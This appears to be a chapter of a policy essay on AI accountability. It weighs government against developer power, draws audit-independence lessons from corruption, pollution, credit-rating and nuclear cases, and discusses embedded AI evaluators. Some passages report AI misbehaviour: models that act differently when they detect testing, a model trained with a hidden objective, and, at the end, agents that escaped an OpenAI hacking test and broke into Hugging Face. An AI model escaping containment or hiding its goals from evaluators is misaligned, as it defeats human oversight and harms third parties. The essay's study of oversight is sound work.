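Benjamin Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007) tested public participation against official audits in more than 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads with government money. Olken told some villages, chosen at random, that government auditors would definitely inspect their project, when the usual chance of an audit was about 4 per cent. In others he sent out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials explained their spending, and in some of these he also handed out anonymous comment forms. Engineers then dug samples from the finished roads and estimated what each road should have cost. Olken treated the difference between that estimate and the village's accounts as missing money.

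Making an audit certain cut missing spending by about 8 percentage points, from nearly 28 per cent of the cost. Inviting more villagers to the meetings raised attendance but had little effect on missing spending on average. The invitations reduced theft from wages, which workers could notice in their own pay, but not theft of materials, which made up most of the cost. The comment forms worked better when schools handed them out than when neighbourhood heads did, presumably because the heads could favour their friends.

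This is strong evidence, because Olken assigned the treatments at random and measured the roads themselves. Village roads are very different from frontier models, but the reasons for the result probably carry over. Users can notice when a chatbot lies to them or encourages a child to harm herself, but not when a developer exaggerates its tests for biological weapons, and no single user gains much by investigating. The public is therefore likely to monitor AI well when the harm reaches people directly, but badly when the problem is in a technical document. The comment-form results also suggest that a complaints system for AI should not be run through the company being complained about.

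Olken's result is evidence against replacing auditors with public participation, but it is much weaker evidence against Pettit's view, which includes auditors among the public's representatives. Someone still had to decide that auditors should inspect the roads, and the auditors in Olken's experiment presented their findings at an open village meeting.

### Which public counts

Even a perfect American democracy would leave out most of the people whom American AI companies affect. The political scientists Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, distinguish accountability to those who delegated power from accountability to those affected by its use. Within a democratic country the two groups are roughly the same, since voters both choose the government and live under it. Across borders the groups differ, and there is no world electorate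 that includes both.

*The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* argues that one nation's control of nuclear weapons cannot be democratic, because it excludes most of the people a war would kill. Bogiatzis-Gibbons accepts the principle that those affected by an activity should control it, but sees practical limits. States are very unlikely to give foreigners a vote, and nobody can say precisely who is affected by an AI system or how much. If everyone with any stake could veto a model, no developer would release anything.

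Wider ownership is one way to include foreigners. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes letting companies develop AGI while encouraging people around the world to buy their shares. This would spread the profits more widely than a national stake would. But people need savings to buy shares, so the poorest would still have no say.

Grant and Keohane list seven ways to hold power-holders to account without a world election, including courts, markets, the judgement of similar organisations, and public reputation. People who never delegated any power can use some of them. A foreign government can also speak for its own citizens. In October 2026, an Australian parliamentary hearing discussed an OpenAI agent's access to files of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Australians had no vote on how OpenAI trained or tested its agents,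 and a patient cannot protect her Medicare records by cancelling a ChatGPT subscription. Their parliament could at least ask questions in public on their behalf.

But a parliament has little power to demand answers from people abroad. An Australian committee can summon a witness who is in Australia, but in practice it cannot force an executive to come from California. Its real leverage is over OpenAI's business in Australia, which Australian law can restrict or fine. Hamilton considers national regulation inadequate because a multinational company can exploit the gaps between countries. If a country's market is small, the company may choose to leave rather than answer.

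## Whether governments or companies are the greater danger

The leading American developers cannot easily escape the federal government's authority. Their offices, staff and biggest customers are in the United States, where the government can cancel their contracts, fine them or stop their exports. Supporters of regulation rely on that power, while many supporters of markets fear it more than anything a company could do. This disagreement divides the two groups more than any other.

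David Sacks took the position in 2026 that governments are the greater danger. Speaking against AI regulation on his podcast, *All-In*, he asked who would guard the guardians, as Fair Observer's *The End of the Negotiation* (2026) recounts. The argument behind the question is that people whom a company mistreats can go to a rival or to court. A state has no rival on its own territory, commands the police and appoints the judges, so nobody could restrain it if it also controlled AI.

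Sacks extends this distrust to private standards that a government might later adopt. Shortform's *World's First Trillionaire, Anthropic Fable Banned, The New Oligarchs, Iran Peace Deal* (2026), a summary of a June episode of the podcast, reports that the hosts preferred industry self-regulation to government intervention. By August the industry had proposed a self-regulatory body, and Sacks called it a "Trojan horse", according to Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026). He expected its voluntary tests to become compulsory. Demis Hassabis's plan does end in compulsory tests, so he and Sacks mainly disagree about whether tests should become compulsory.

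Fair Observer replies that Sacks recognises only state power. The people who control an AI developer already decide who may use its models and what the models will refuse to do, and no voter chose them. The article's example of a private ruler is Elon Musk, who holds about 40 per cent of the shares in SpaceX, the owner of xAI, but about 79 per cent of the votes, so only a vote he controls can remove him.

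The article also applies the question to Sacks himself. He was the White House's AI and crypto "czar" until ten weeks before the episode, and his status exempted him from Senate confirmation and full financial disclosure. He kept his venture capital fund while making policy for industries it invested in. A White House memo recorded that he had sold over $200 million in digital assets, which removed part of the conflict of interest but also showed how large it had been. This does not make his argument wrong, but it weakens the assumption that the state and the companies are separate powers.

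### The contract with the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, offers evidence both to those who fear governments more and to those who fear companies more. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the facts, most of which neither party contests.

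American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the company won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms of use let the military use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine kills without a human making the decision. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude or switch it off, so it had only the contract to rely on. The Pentagon gave the company a top-secret clearance while these limits were in force.

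In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded a new clause that would allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic kept its restrictions on killing without supervision and on surveillance of Americans, but gave up most of the others. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without supervision. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers never anticipated, so a promise to obey the law would not protect Americans from them.

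Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth answered that elected leaders decide how the country fights. He told Anthropic on 24 February 2026 that his other suppliers would "never hold any veto power" over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary who ran the negotiations, complained of depending on a provider that wanted to "insert their policy preferences in the middle of an operation", as quoted in Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us*. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders had said in December that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either limit. Even people who share Anthropic's worries might not want a commander to have to wait for a company's permission.

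The Pentagon could have avoided this by buying from another company, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. Reason reports that the contract with its new supplier, OpenAI, allows "all lawful purposes" and restricts autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The department can rewrite its policy, so the restriction depends partly on the department it is meant to restrain.

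Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both dangerous and indispensable. At 3.47 p.m. on the day of the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with up to six months for the Pentagon to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth barred all military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company, including those unrelated to defence.

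### Two courts disagree

The Pentagon then made the label official under two statutes, which sent the dispute to two courts. Anthropic could challenge the first designation, made under a 2010 procurement law, in California. The second used the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which gives a company 60 days to petition the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

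The 2010 law concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Pentagon's entire justification was a four-page memo by Michael, which warned that Anthropic might have hidden ways into its models or might disable them during an operation. In court the government retreated, conceding that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. It relied instead on its distrust of a company that had criticised it in the press. The California court also noted that the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract, saying "we are very close here".

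The court suspended the president's ban, Hegseth's ban and the first designation from 2 April, 34 days after the two men announced the bans. The government's purchasing agency restored Anthropic's products the next day, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. On 27 August the court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand and exceeded its powers under the 2010 law. The judge added that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes.

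In April, by contrast, the appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the second designation, although it accepted that Anthropic's refusal had been the "impetus" for it (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchases during a war. At the hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer argued that a government dissatisfied with a model can choose not to buy it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). On 25 September the court ruled for the government, holding that it was Hegseth's job to balance the risks of a new technology. One of the three judges, Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissented over what counts as a supply-chain risk. On 13 October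 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed as open in mid-November.

For now, the courts have lifted the punishment that affected civilian business, but a designation that keeps Anthropic out of sensitive Pentagon contracts remains in force. The dispute supports Sacks's fear, because officials used a power meant for use against saboteurs on a company that disagreed with them. It also supports his critics, because an executive and a cabinet secretary were settling by contract whether the military could use AI to watch Americans, and Congress had passed no law that answered the question.

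### Eighteen days without Fable

The 12 June 2026 order against Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models was an "Is Informed" letter, according to Lawfare. The Commerce Department can send such a letter without writing a general rule or inviting comments first. Anthropic withdrew both models within hours.

The government had a security reason for the June order, the Fable jailbreak, and lifted it after 18 days. The order is therefore weaker evidence of malice than the Pentagon's designation. But it did more damage to bystanders, because customers around the world lost a product though they had been accused of nothing.

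They also had few ways to challenge the order. American courts normally review agency decisions under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a judge strike down a decision that is arbitrary or skipped a required procedure. The Export Control Reform Act, probably the legal basis for the letter, exempts export-control decisions from that review. A challenger can still argue that the department violated the constitution or acted entirely outside the statute, but that is harder to prove. Legion LegalTech, a start-up, sued on 22 June on statutory and constitutional grounds. Commerce withdrew the order eight days later, so customers regained access to the models through Anthropic's negotiations rather than a court ruling. StationLM's *All-In with Chamath, Jason, Sacks & Friedberg*, an online summary of a podcast episode, credits the settlement to Tom Brown, who had replaced Amodei as lead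 negotiator. If that is right, access to two of the world's most capable models depended partly on how well the negotiators got along.

Anthropic's customers would have been no better protected if the company had withdrawn the models for its own reasons. Some might have had a claim under their contracts, but none could have made the company switch Fable back on.

In both episodes, officials used existing procurement and export powers, so declining to regulate AI would not have prevented either one. A statute written for AI could require evidence, published reasons and a quick hearing before the government stops a model. Sacks could reply that a new statute would only add to the government's powers. To meet that objection, Congress would have to forbid officials from using the older laws for the same purpose.

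### What restrains the president

Courts restrained the government in the Pentagon dispute, although they took months and disagreed with one another. Congress did less. The 2010 law required Hegseth to find that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available and to notify several congressional committees. His letters did not describe what alternatives he had considered, and the committees could not veto the designation. The Democratic majorities that take office in January will not need Trump's agreement to summon officials or refuse to fund a programme, but they will need his signature, or many Republican votes, to change the law.

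Inspectors general, who audit and investigate federal departments from within, are also easier to remove than they seem. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the Pentagon's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A federal judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone, because the president could give notice and dismiss them again.

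Another way to restrain a president is to give power to an agency whose leaders he cannot dismiss at will. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, was the best-known example. Its five commissioners served seven-year terms, and a president could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump dismissed the two Democrats because their service did not fit his priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

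On 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) against Rebecca Slaughter, a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) commissioner whom the president had fired. The Court struck down the commissioners' protection from being fired without cause and overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had upheld it. The majority held that the FTC exercises executive power, which belongs to the president, when it writes binding rules, investigates companies and sues them. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) describes similar dismissals at agencies that protect people from workplace discrimination and unsafe products.

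Chief Justice John Roberts argued, in effect, that the chain of guardians can end with the voters. If the president can dismiss every official who uses his power, they answer to him and he answers to the people. A commissioner whom nobody can dismiss does not answer to voters, even indirectly. But voters judge a president only once every four years, on everything at once, and a president in his second term cannot run again. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the ruling gave the president "power unknown even to the English Crown", HR Dive reports.

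The Supreme Court left open the possibility of treating the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, differently because of its history. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) reports that on the same day, the Court ruled that the administration had wrongly denied a Federal Reserve governor the chance to argue her case before her dismissal. A new AI agency would not have the Federal Reserve's history, which goes back to the country's first national banks.

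If Congress created a federal AI regulator that could fine developers or block their models, a president could almost certainly dismiss its leaders at will, whatever the statute said. The Treasury-backed plan for an AI watchdog under the Securities and Exchange Commission would have the same weakness, since that commission also enforces the law. Congress could still give the regulator expert staff and a clear procedure, but it could not stop a president from replacing its head for fining a friendly company or sparing a hostile one.

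Congress has other ways to keep part of the work outside the president's control. Roberts wrote that it may create independent agencies "to assist it with its functions", as quoted in Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*. An AI inspectorate that reported to Congress could examine models and publish its findings, as the Government Accountability Office does with public spending, but it could not order a developer to do anything. Congress could also require the regulator to get a judge's approval before blocking a model, an option in Anthropic's framework. A president cannot dismiss judges or the state attorneys general who enforce laws such as California's SB 53. The ruling therefore makes it riskier to override state laws with a federal one, because enforcement would be left to officials the president can dismiss.

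### Weighing the two dangers

| | Government | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Whom can it harm? | Anyone within reach of its laws, police or army | Its users, and anyone whom a dangerous model harms |
| What can it reverse? | A ban or a blacklisting, but not a death or years of secret surveillance | A withdrawal or a bad rule, but not a death or the spread of copied model weights |
| Who can stop it? | Courts, legislators and voters | Rivals, courts, regulators and sometimes its own staff |
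| What happened in 2026? | Officials punished a critic and cut off a product worldwide | A company chose alone who could defend themselves with Mythos |

A state can do more deliberate harm than a company because it can use force and change the law to permit what it does. But a company can also have great technical power. Andrea Miotti, who campaigns for a ban on superintelligent AI, writes in Persuasion that the head of the National Security Agency confirmed that Anthropic's Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. If the report is accurate, a private company had built a weapon that few states could match. Anthropic would still have committed a crime by using it without permission, whereas a government could authorize its own use.

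The remedies against governments and companies are also unequal. Apart from its competitors and staff, nearly everything that restrains a developer works through the state, including courts that enforce contracts or award damages and regulators that impose fines. Companies offer little protection against a bad government, because a developer can restrain it only by refusing to help, and that works only if its rivals refuse too.

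Both sides have most to fear from governments and companies merging their power. In June 2026 Trump hinted that he favoured government stakes in AI companies, while Sacks warned against nationalisation (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). Sacks and his critics should both oppose such stakes, since a government that owns part of a developer has a reason to want early releases. Appointments can also merge the two powers. Fair Observer points out that Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests heavily in AI and defence technology, sits on the board that advises Hegseth on defence policy. If the people who run the state have the same interests as those who run the developers, companies will not refuse bad orders and officials will not stop bad releases. A leader who wanted to use AI to seize power would need that kind of cooperation.

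Reason argues that neither governments nor companies should be trusted, and that developers should build respect for liberty into the models themselves. It quotes the whistleblower Edward Snowden, who wants systems designed so that there is never "a head that the state can point a gun at". This is possible with encrypted messages because the company that carries them cannot read them. It is much harder with an AI model, because whoever holds the weights can retrain it with different values.

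The choice depends heavily on rare events. Suppose a government power to block models would prevent accidents that cost $20 billion a year on average, but that each year there is a 20 per cent chance that officials abuse it, at a cost of $50 billion in lost services. The expected cost of abuse is $10 billion a year, so the power is worth having. Now suppose that one abuse in ten also lets a government silence its opponents for good, a loss we value at $2 trillion. That adds 0.2 × 0.1 × $2 trillion, or $40 billion a year, and the power is no longer worth having. A small chance of an irreversible accident that the power would prevent could just as easily make it worth having again.

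The two disputes of 2026 are weak evidence about those rare events, because they involved one company and one administration, and most of the damage was reversible. Researchers could learn more by counting how often officials have used comparable powers, such as export notices, product recalls and the exclusion of contractors, how many of these actions courts later found unlawful, and how long the victims waited for relief. They would also need to count dangerous releases and concealed test results at AI companies, which would be possible only with compulsory disclosure. If courts reversed most abuses within weeks while developers regularly hid serious dangers, that would favour a strong regulator. Sacks would have the better case if officials often ignored the courts, or if judges usually deferred to any mention of national security, as the appeals court in Washington largely did.

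## Whether it matters who chooses and pays the inspector

Inspectors would have to report everything they find for anyone to count the dangers that AI developers conceal. An inspector who needs the company's business has a reason to leave something out, and people disagree about whether that reason is strong enough to matter.

Defenders of private auditing reply that clients pay an auditor for its reputation, so if the public catches it approving something false, its approval becomes worthless to every other client. *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies*, a theoretical paper on the agencies that rate how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, argues that reputation keeps ratings sound whether borrowers or investors pay. *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) summarises the critics' answer that payments from clients distort ratings whenever the fear of losing reputation or of being penalised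 by a regulator is too weak to prevent it.

An auditor's incentive to report a client's problems depends partly on how many clients it has. Imagine an auditor that earns $1 million a year from each client and will lose any client it criticises. If it hides a problem, there is a 10 per cent chance that the truth comes out and every client leaves. With 50 clients, it would risk an expected $5 million to keep $1 million, so it does better financially by reporting the problem. With five clients, it would risk only $500,000, so it does better by staying silent. The number of frontier developers is much closer to five than to 50. Even an auditor with many clients may fail to report problems. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had thousands of clients when it approved Enron's misleading accounts, and in 2000 it earned $52 million from Enron, more than half of it for services other than auditing.

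### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that the arrangement matters comes from a field experiment in Gujarat, a state in western India. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied 473 factories around two cities. Each factory had to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured its pollution and reported to the state's pollution control board. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of factory, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were therefore probably not taking all the measurements.

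In 2009 and 2010 the researchers moved 233 of the factories, chosen at random, to a different system:

1. A lottery assigned each factory its auditor.
2. The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever the report said.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

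The other 240 factories continued to choose and pay their own auditors. Those auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the legal limit, often placing them just below it. The new system made these false reports about 80 per cent less likely. Average pollution from the factories under the new system then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest factories made the largest cuts.

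Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year, and they reported more truthfully at the factories where the pool paid them. The improvement therefore came from the terms of the work, not from honest firms replacing dishonest ones.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so they cannot tell how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. Without rechecks of the readings, a factory could add a bribe to the auditor's fixed fee. If factories still hired their own auditors, auditors would still profit from a reputation for leniency. Like the planted errors in David Rahman's model, the rechecks show whether the auditor really looked.

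Inspectors working for the state did not automatically do better. In a separate part of the project, the researchers hired retired pollution board staff and raised official inspections from about two a year to about four. Preliminary results in a companion report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), show more citations for violations but no significant fall in pollution. The researchers think the threat was too weak because several steps still separated an inspection from a penalty. The audit reform also relied on the state, since the board could close a factory or have its electricity cut off.

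### When Standard & Poor's changed its customers

Rating agencies once earned their money by selling reports to investors. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used this difference in timing to compare the agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P switched, its ratings rose to match Moody's. They rose only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, because the issuer was likely to pay high fees or had weak credit.

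Jiang and colleagues calculate that the average rise was about 20 per cent of a rating category, which lowered the interest rate on a bond by roughly a tenth of a percentage point. This bias is modest compared with Gujarat's. Investors eventually learn whether a bond defaults, so a rating agency that inflates its clients' ratings leaves evidence.

The comparison with Moody's rules out a general change in bond quality, but it does not prove that the higher ratings were wrong. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) finds that agencies paid by issuers became relatively better at predicting defaults, and predicted them sooner. It interprets the higher ratings as a sign of better information, which companies may share more freely with an agency they have hired. However, a study described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest*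 (2018) found that raters paid by an investor leaned towards that investor's interests, though less so when the rated company had sophisticated shareholders or lenders to scrutinise the result.

AI evaluators face the same dilemma. A developer may open its records to an evaluator it trusts, but it may trust that evaluator for being lenient. According to *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies*, having the issuer pay for a rating works well only if the issuer can be made to disclose a rating it dislikes. The same condition applies to AI developers that pay for evaluations.

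### Chemical plants, reactors and brokers

An industry can also inspect itself collectively. The American chemical industry started a programme called Responsible Care in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of chemical companies generally. Members adopted more than 100 management practices but set their own targets and graded their own progress. Their trade association could expel a company that fell short, but had never done so.

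In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox compared members with other chemical firms from 1987 to 1996, using data on toxic emissions from 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. They weighted each chemical by toxicity and judged each plant against others of similar size in the same branch of the industry. Members started out dirtier than comparable non-members and then improved more slowly.

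The slower improvement may not be a real effect. It was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between firms, and members may have reported their emissions more carefully. The safer conclusion is that membership did not visibly help. Like Responsible Care, the White House Accord asks companies to maintain controls without setting a level of safety they must reach. It does ask for an outside auditor, which Responsible Care did not have at the time.

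The inspectorate that nuclear operators set up after Three Mile Island, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), has a much better reputation. The operators pay for it jointly, so it depends on the industry's money but not on any one plant's decision to hire it. Its inspectors grade each plant, and chief executives hear one another's grades at a private meeting. Joseph Rees, who wrote a history of INPO, considers it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. King and Lenox report three conditions that he thought set it apart from Responsible Care:

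| Rees's condition | Does it hold for frontier AI in the United States? |
|---|---|
| Only a small number of companies took part | Yes |
| Government regulation limited competition between them | No, developers compete hard for customers and speed |
| The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could punish offenders | No federal AI safety regulator has such a power |

Rees called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO twice showed the commission a damning assessment of a member, and the commission then made its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown. It is hard to establish how much INPO contributed to safety, because every American nuclear operator joined and the commission tightened its own rules after the accident that led to INPO's creation. But INPO's record shows that inspectors can be strict when the industry funds them, provided that no single company can dismiss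 them.

FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator, also has a public agency behind it, but its record is less encouraging. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, used FINRA's public database to trace the careers of American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. The study covered 1.2 million advisers, according to PLANADVISER's *Many Advisers With Misconduct Records Are Reemployed*. Seven per cent had a record of misconduct, and at some of the largest firms more than 15 per cent did. About a third of the offenders had offended more than once. Roughly half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but Egan and colleagues found in a 2016 draft that 44 per cent of these were soon working in finance again. Advisers with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

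The study did not compare FINRA with a public regulator, so it cannot show that one would have done better. It does show the limits of disclosure. FINRA publishes the records, but many small investors do not know the database exists, and employers hire offenders anyway. This fits Graham Steele's view that self-regulation can only be part of a larger system. A critical report on an AI model would likewise have little effect if no customer read it and no official acted on it.

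### Who inspects AI developers now

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to place outside evaluators inside Anthropic with employee-like access, and Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI. Each company has since chosen its own evaluators.

Anthropic's first evaluator was the consultancy Accenture, which it pays directly. The two companies already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide points out in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Anthropic's own criteria, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), are that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. Accenture is large enough that it could meet those criteria, yet its joint business with Anthropic could still break the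 letter's rule.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving employee-like access to METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. Anthropic had earlier discussed pilots in which non-profits would use their own money. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will look for signs that models secretly work against their developers' intentions. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception.

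The terms vary widely. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes METR's terms, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* describe Apollo's.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| What it may examine | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors can see | Material on agreed claims, models and periods |
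| Whom it may question | Staff, whom Anthropic encourages to share information | Staff whom OpenAI has approved, though Apollo may suggest others |
| What the developer may have removed from a report | Narrow categories, such as customer data and details of model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because it is unfavourable |
| May it explain what is missing? | Yes | Yes |

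Apollo also cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo verifies it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm, Apollo can report the refusal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports a complaint from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI responds that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

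Employees also need to feel safe talking to evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak, and a list of approved contacts is unlikely to reassure them.

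Some evaluators serve the developer as much as the public. Goodfire works at OpenAI mainly for the company's own researchers, though it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz likens this to contract work and relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down. At Anthropic, SecureBio, a non-profit that reviews biological risks, needs the company's permission to publish its results. Anthropic can therefore keep unfavorable results private, the same option that makes paid ratings less informative.

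An inspector can depend on a company for access as well as money. An evaluator such as METR that uses its own money would lose no fee by writing a harsh report, but it could lose the access it needs to report anything. Anthropic compares its scheme to bank supervision, in which officials work permanently inside the largest banks, but Anthropic's arrangement is voluntary, while a bank cannot send its examiners away. Banks also get far more examiners. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with the company's documents.

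The Accord extends outside auditing to more companies. Anthropic and OpenAI already have agreements with evaluators, and OpenAI presents its four as part of its commitments under the Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have until the Accord's deadline of 31 December to appoint an auditor if they have not already done so. The auditors will check whether each company's controls work and report to a committee of its board. But the Accord establishes no common auditor or single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. The six companies could therefore each choose their own auditor and pass a different audit, leaving outsiders unable to compare the results.

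### What a trial for AI would need

Gujarat's remedy is easy to copy in principle. Developers could pay a levy into a pool, and a public body could assign them evaluators by lottery. Rechecking the evaluators' work is harder than it was in Gujarat, where an engineer could return to the same chimney with the same kind of instrument, usually less than two weeks later. Two AI evaluators can read the same training records and disagree about whether a model was being deceptive.

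AI is easier to recheck than smoke in one respect, because a developer can save an exact copy of a model for another team to test. That team can verify narrow claims, for example that a safeguard blocks a given list of requests. But research by Apollo and OpenAI showed that models may behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, so two teams could agree and both be wrong.

Planting faults avoids this problem, because the organiser knows the right answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover what it was. The three teams that could study the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, failed. One exercise with four teams is weak evidence, but it suggests that an inspector's access may matter as much as who pays.

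A trial could separate the two. California might run one when it starts approving AI verifiers under SB 813:

1. An independent organiser prepares many models, some with a planted fault, and tells neither the auditors nor the developers which they are.
2. A lottery decides whether the developer chooses and pays the auditor, or a central pool does. A second lottery decides whether the auditor gets deep or limited access.
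3. The auditors publish their verdicts. Developers that chose their own auditor may keep or replace it before a second round, so that leniency can bring repeat business.
4. The organiser counts how many faulty models the auditors passed and how many sound ones they failed.

The trial would not need to be very large if the effect is as big as in Gujarat. If auditors chosen by developers passed 29 per cent of faulty models and auditors assigned by the pool passed 6 per cent, a trial with about 42 faulty models in each group would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. It would need more faulty models if a few auditors did most of the audits, because verdicts from the same auditor tend to be similar, and many more if the bias were as small as in the bond ratings.

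The organiser would also need access to the models, and frontier developers may refuse to let outsiders tamper with copies of their most valuable product. The organiser could use models with public weights instead, but then no developer would care much about the verdict, and the auditors would feel little of the pressure that the trial is meant to measure. Paying the participating companies a bonus for every model that passes could recreate some of that pressure.

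## How quickly each check acts: the Hugging Face break-in of 2026

Even an honest inspection is of little use if it comes too late, and a break-in in July 2026 tested the speed of all four kinds of check. AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) got out of a hacking test at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part over two and a half days, and Hugging Face's whole security team spent two weeks on repairs, according to the Californian lawsuit described in Infobae's *Arizona abrió una investigación penal contra OpenAI por agentes de IA* (2026).

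### From the first signs to the lawsuits

The dates of OpenAI's own response come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | What people did |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team notices agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
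| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal system and switches it off |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, whose staff detect and stop them |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI detects the activity, tells Hugging Face a day later and admits it publicly the day after that |
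| August | Fifteen states demand answers, and Alabama starts an investigation |
| 26 August | OpenAI and a team of outside researchers publish separate reports |
| 9 September | Senator Josh Hawley opens an inquiry |
| 21 September | A scientific panel set up by the United Nations publishes a brief on the incident |
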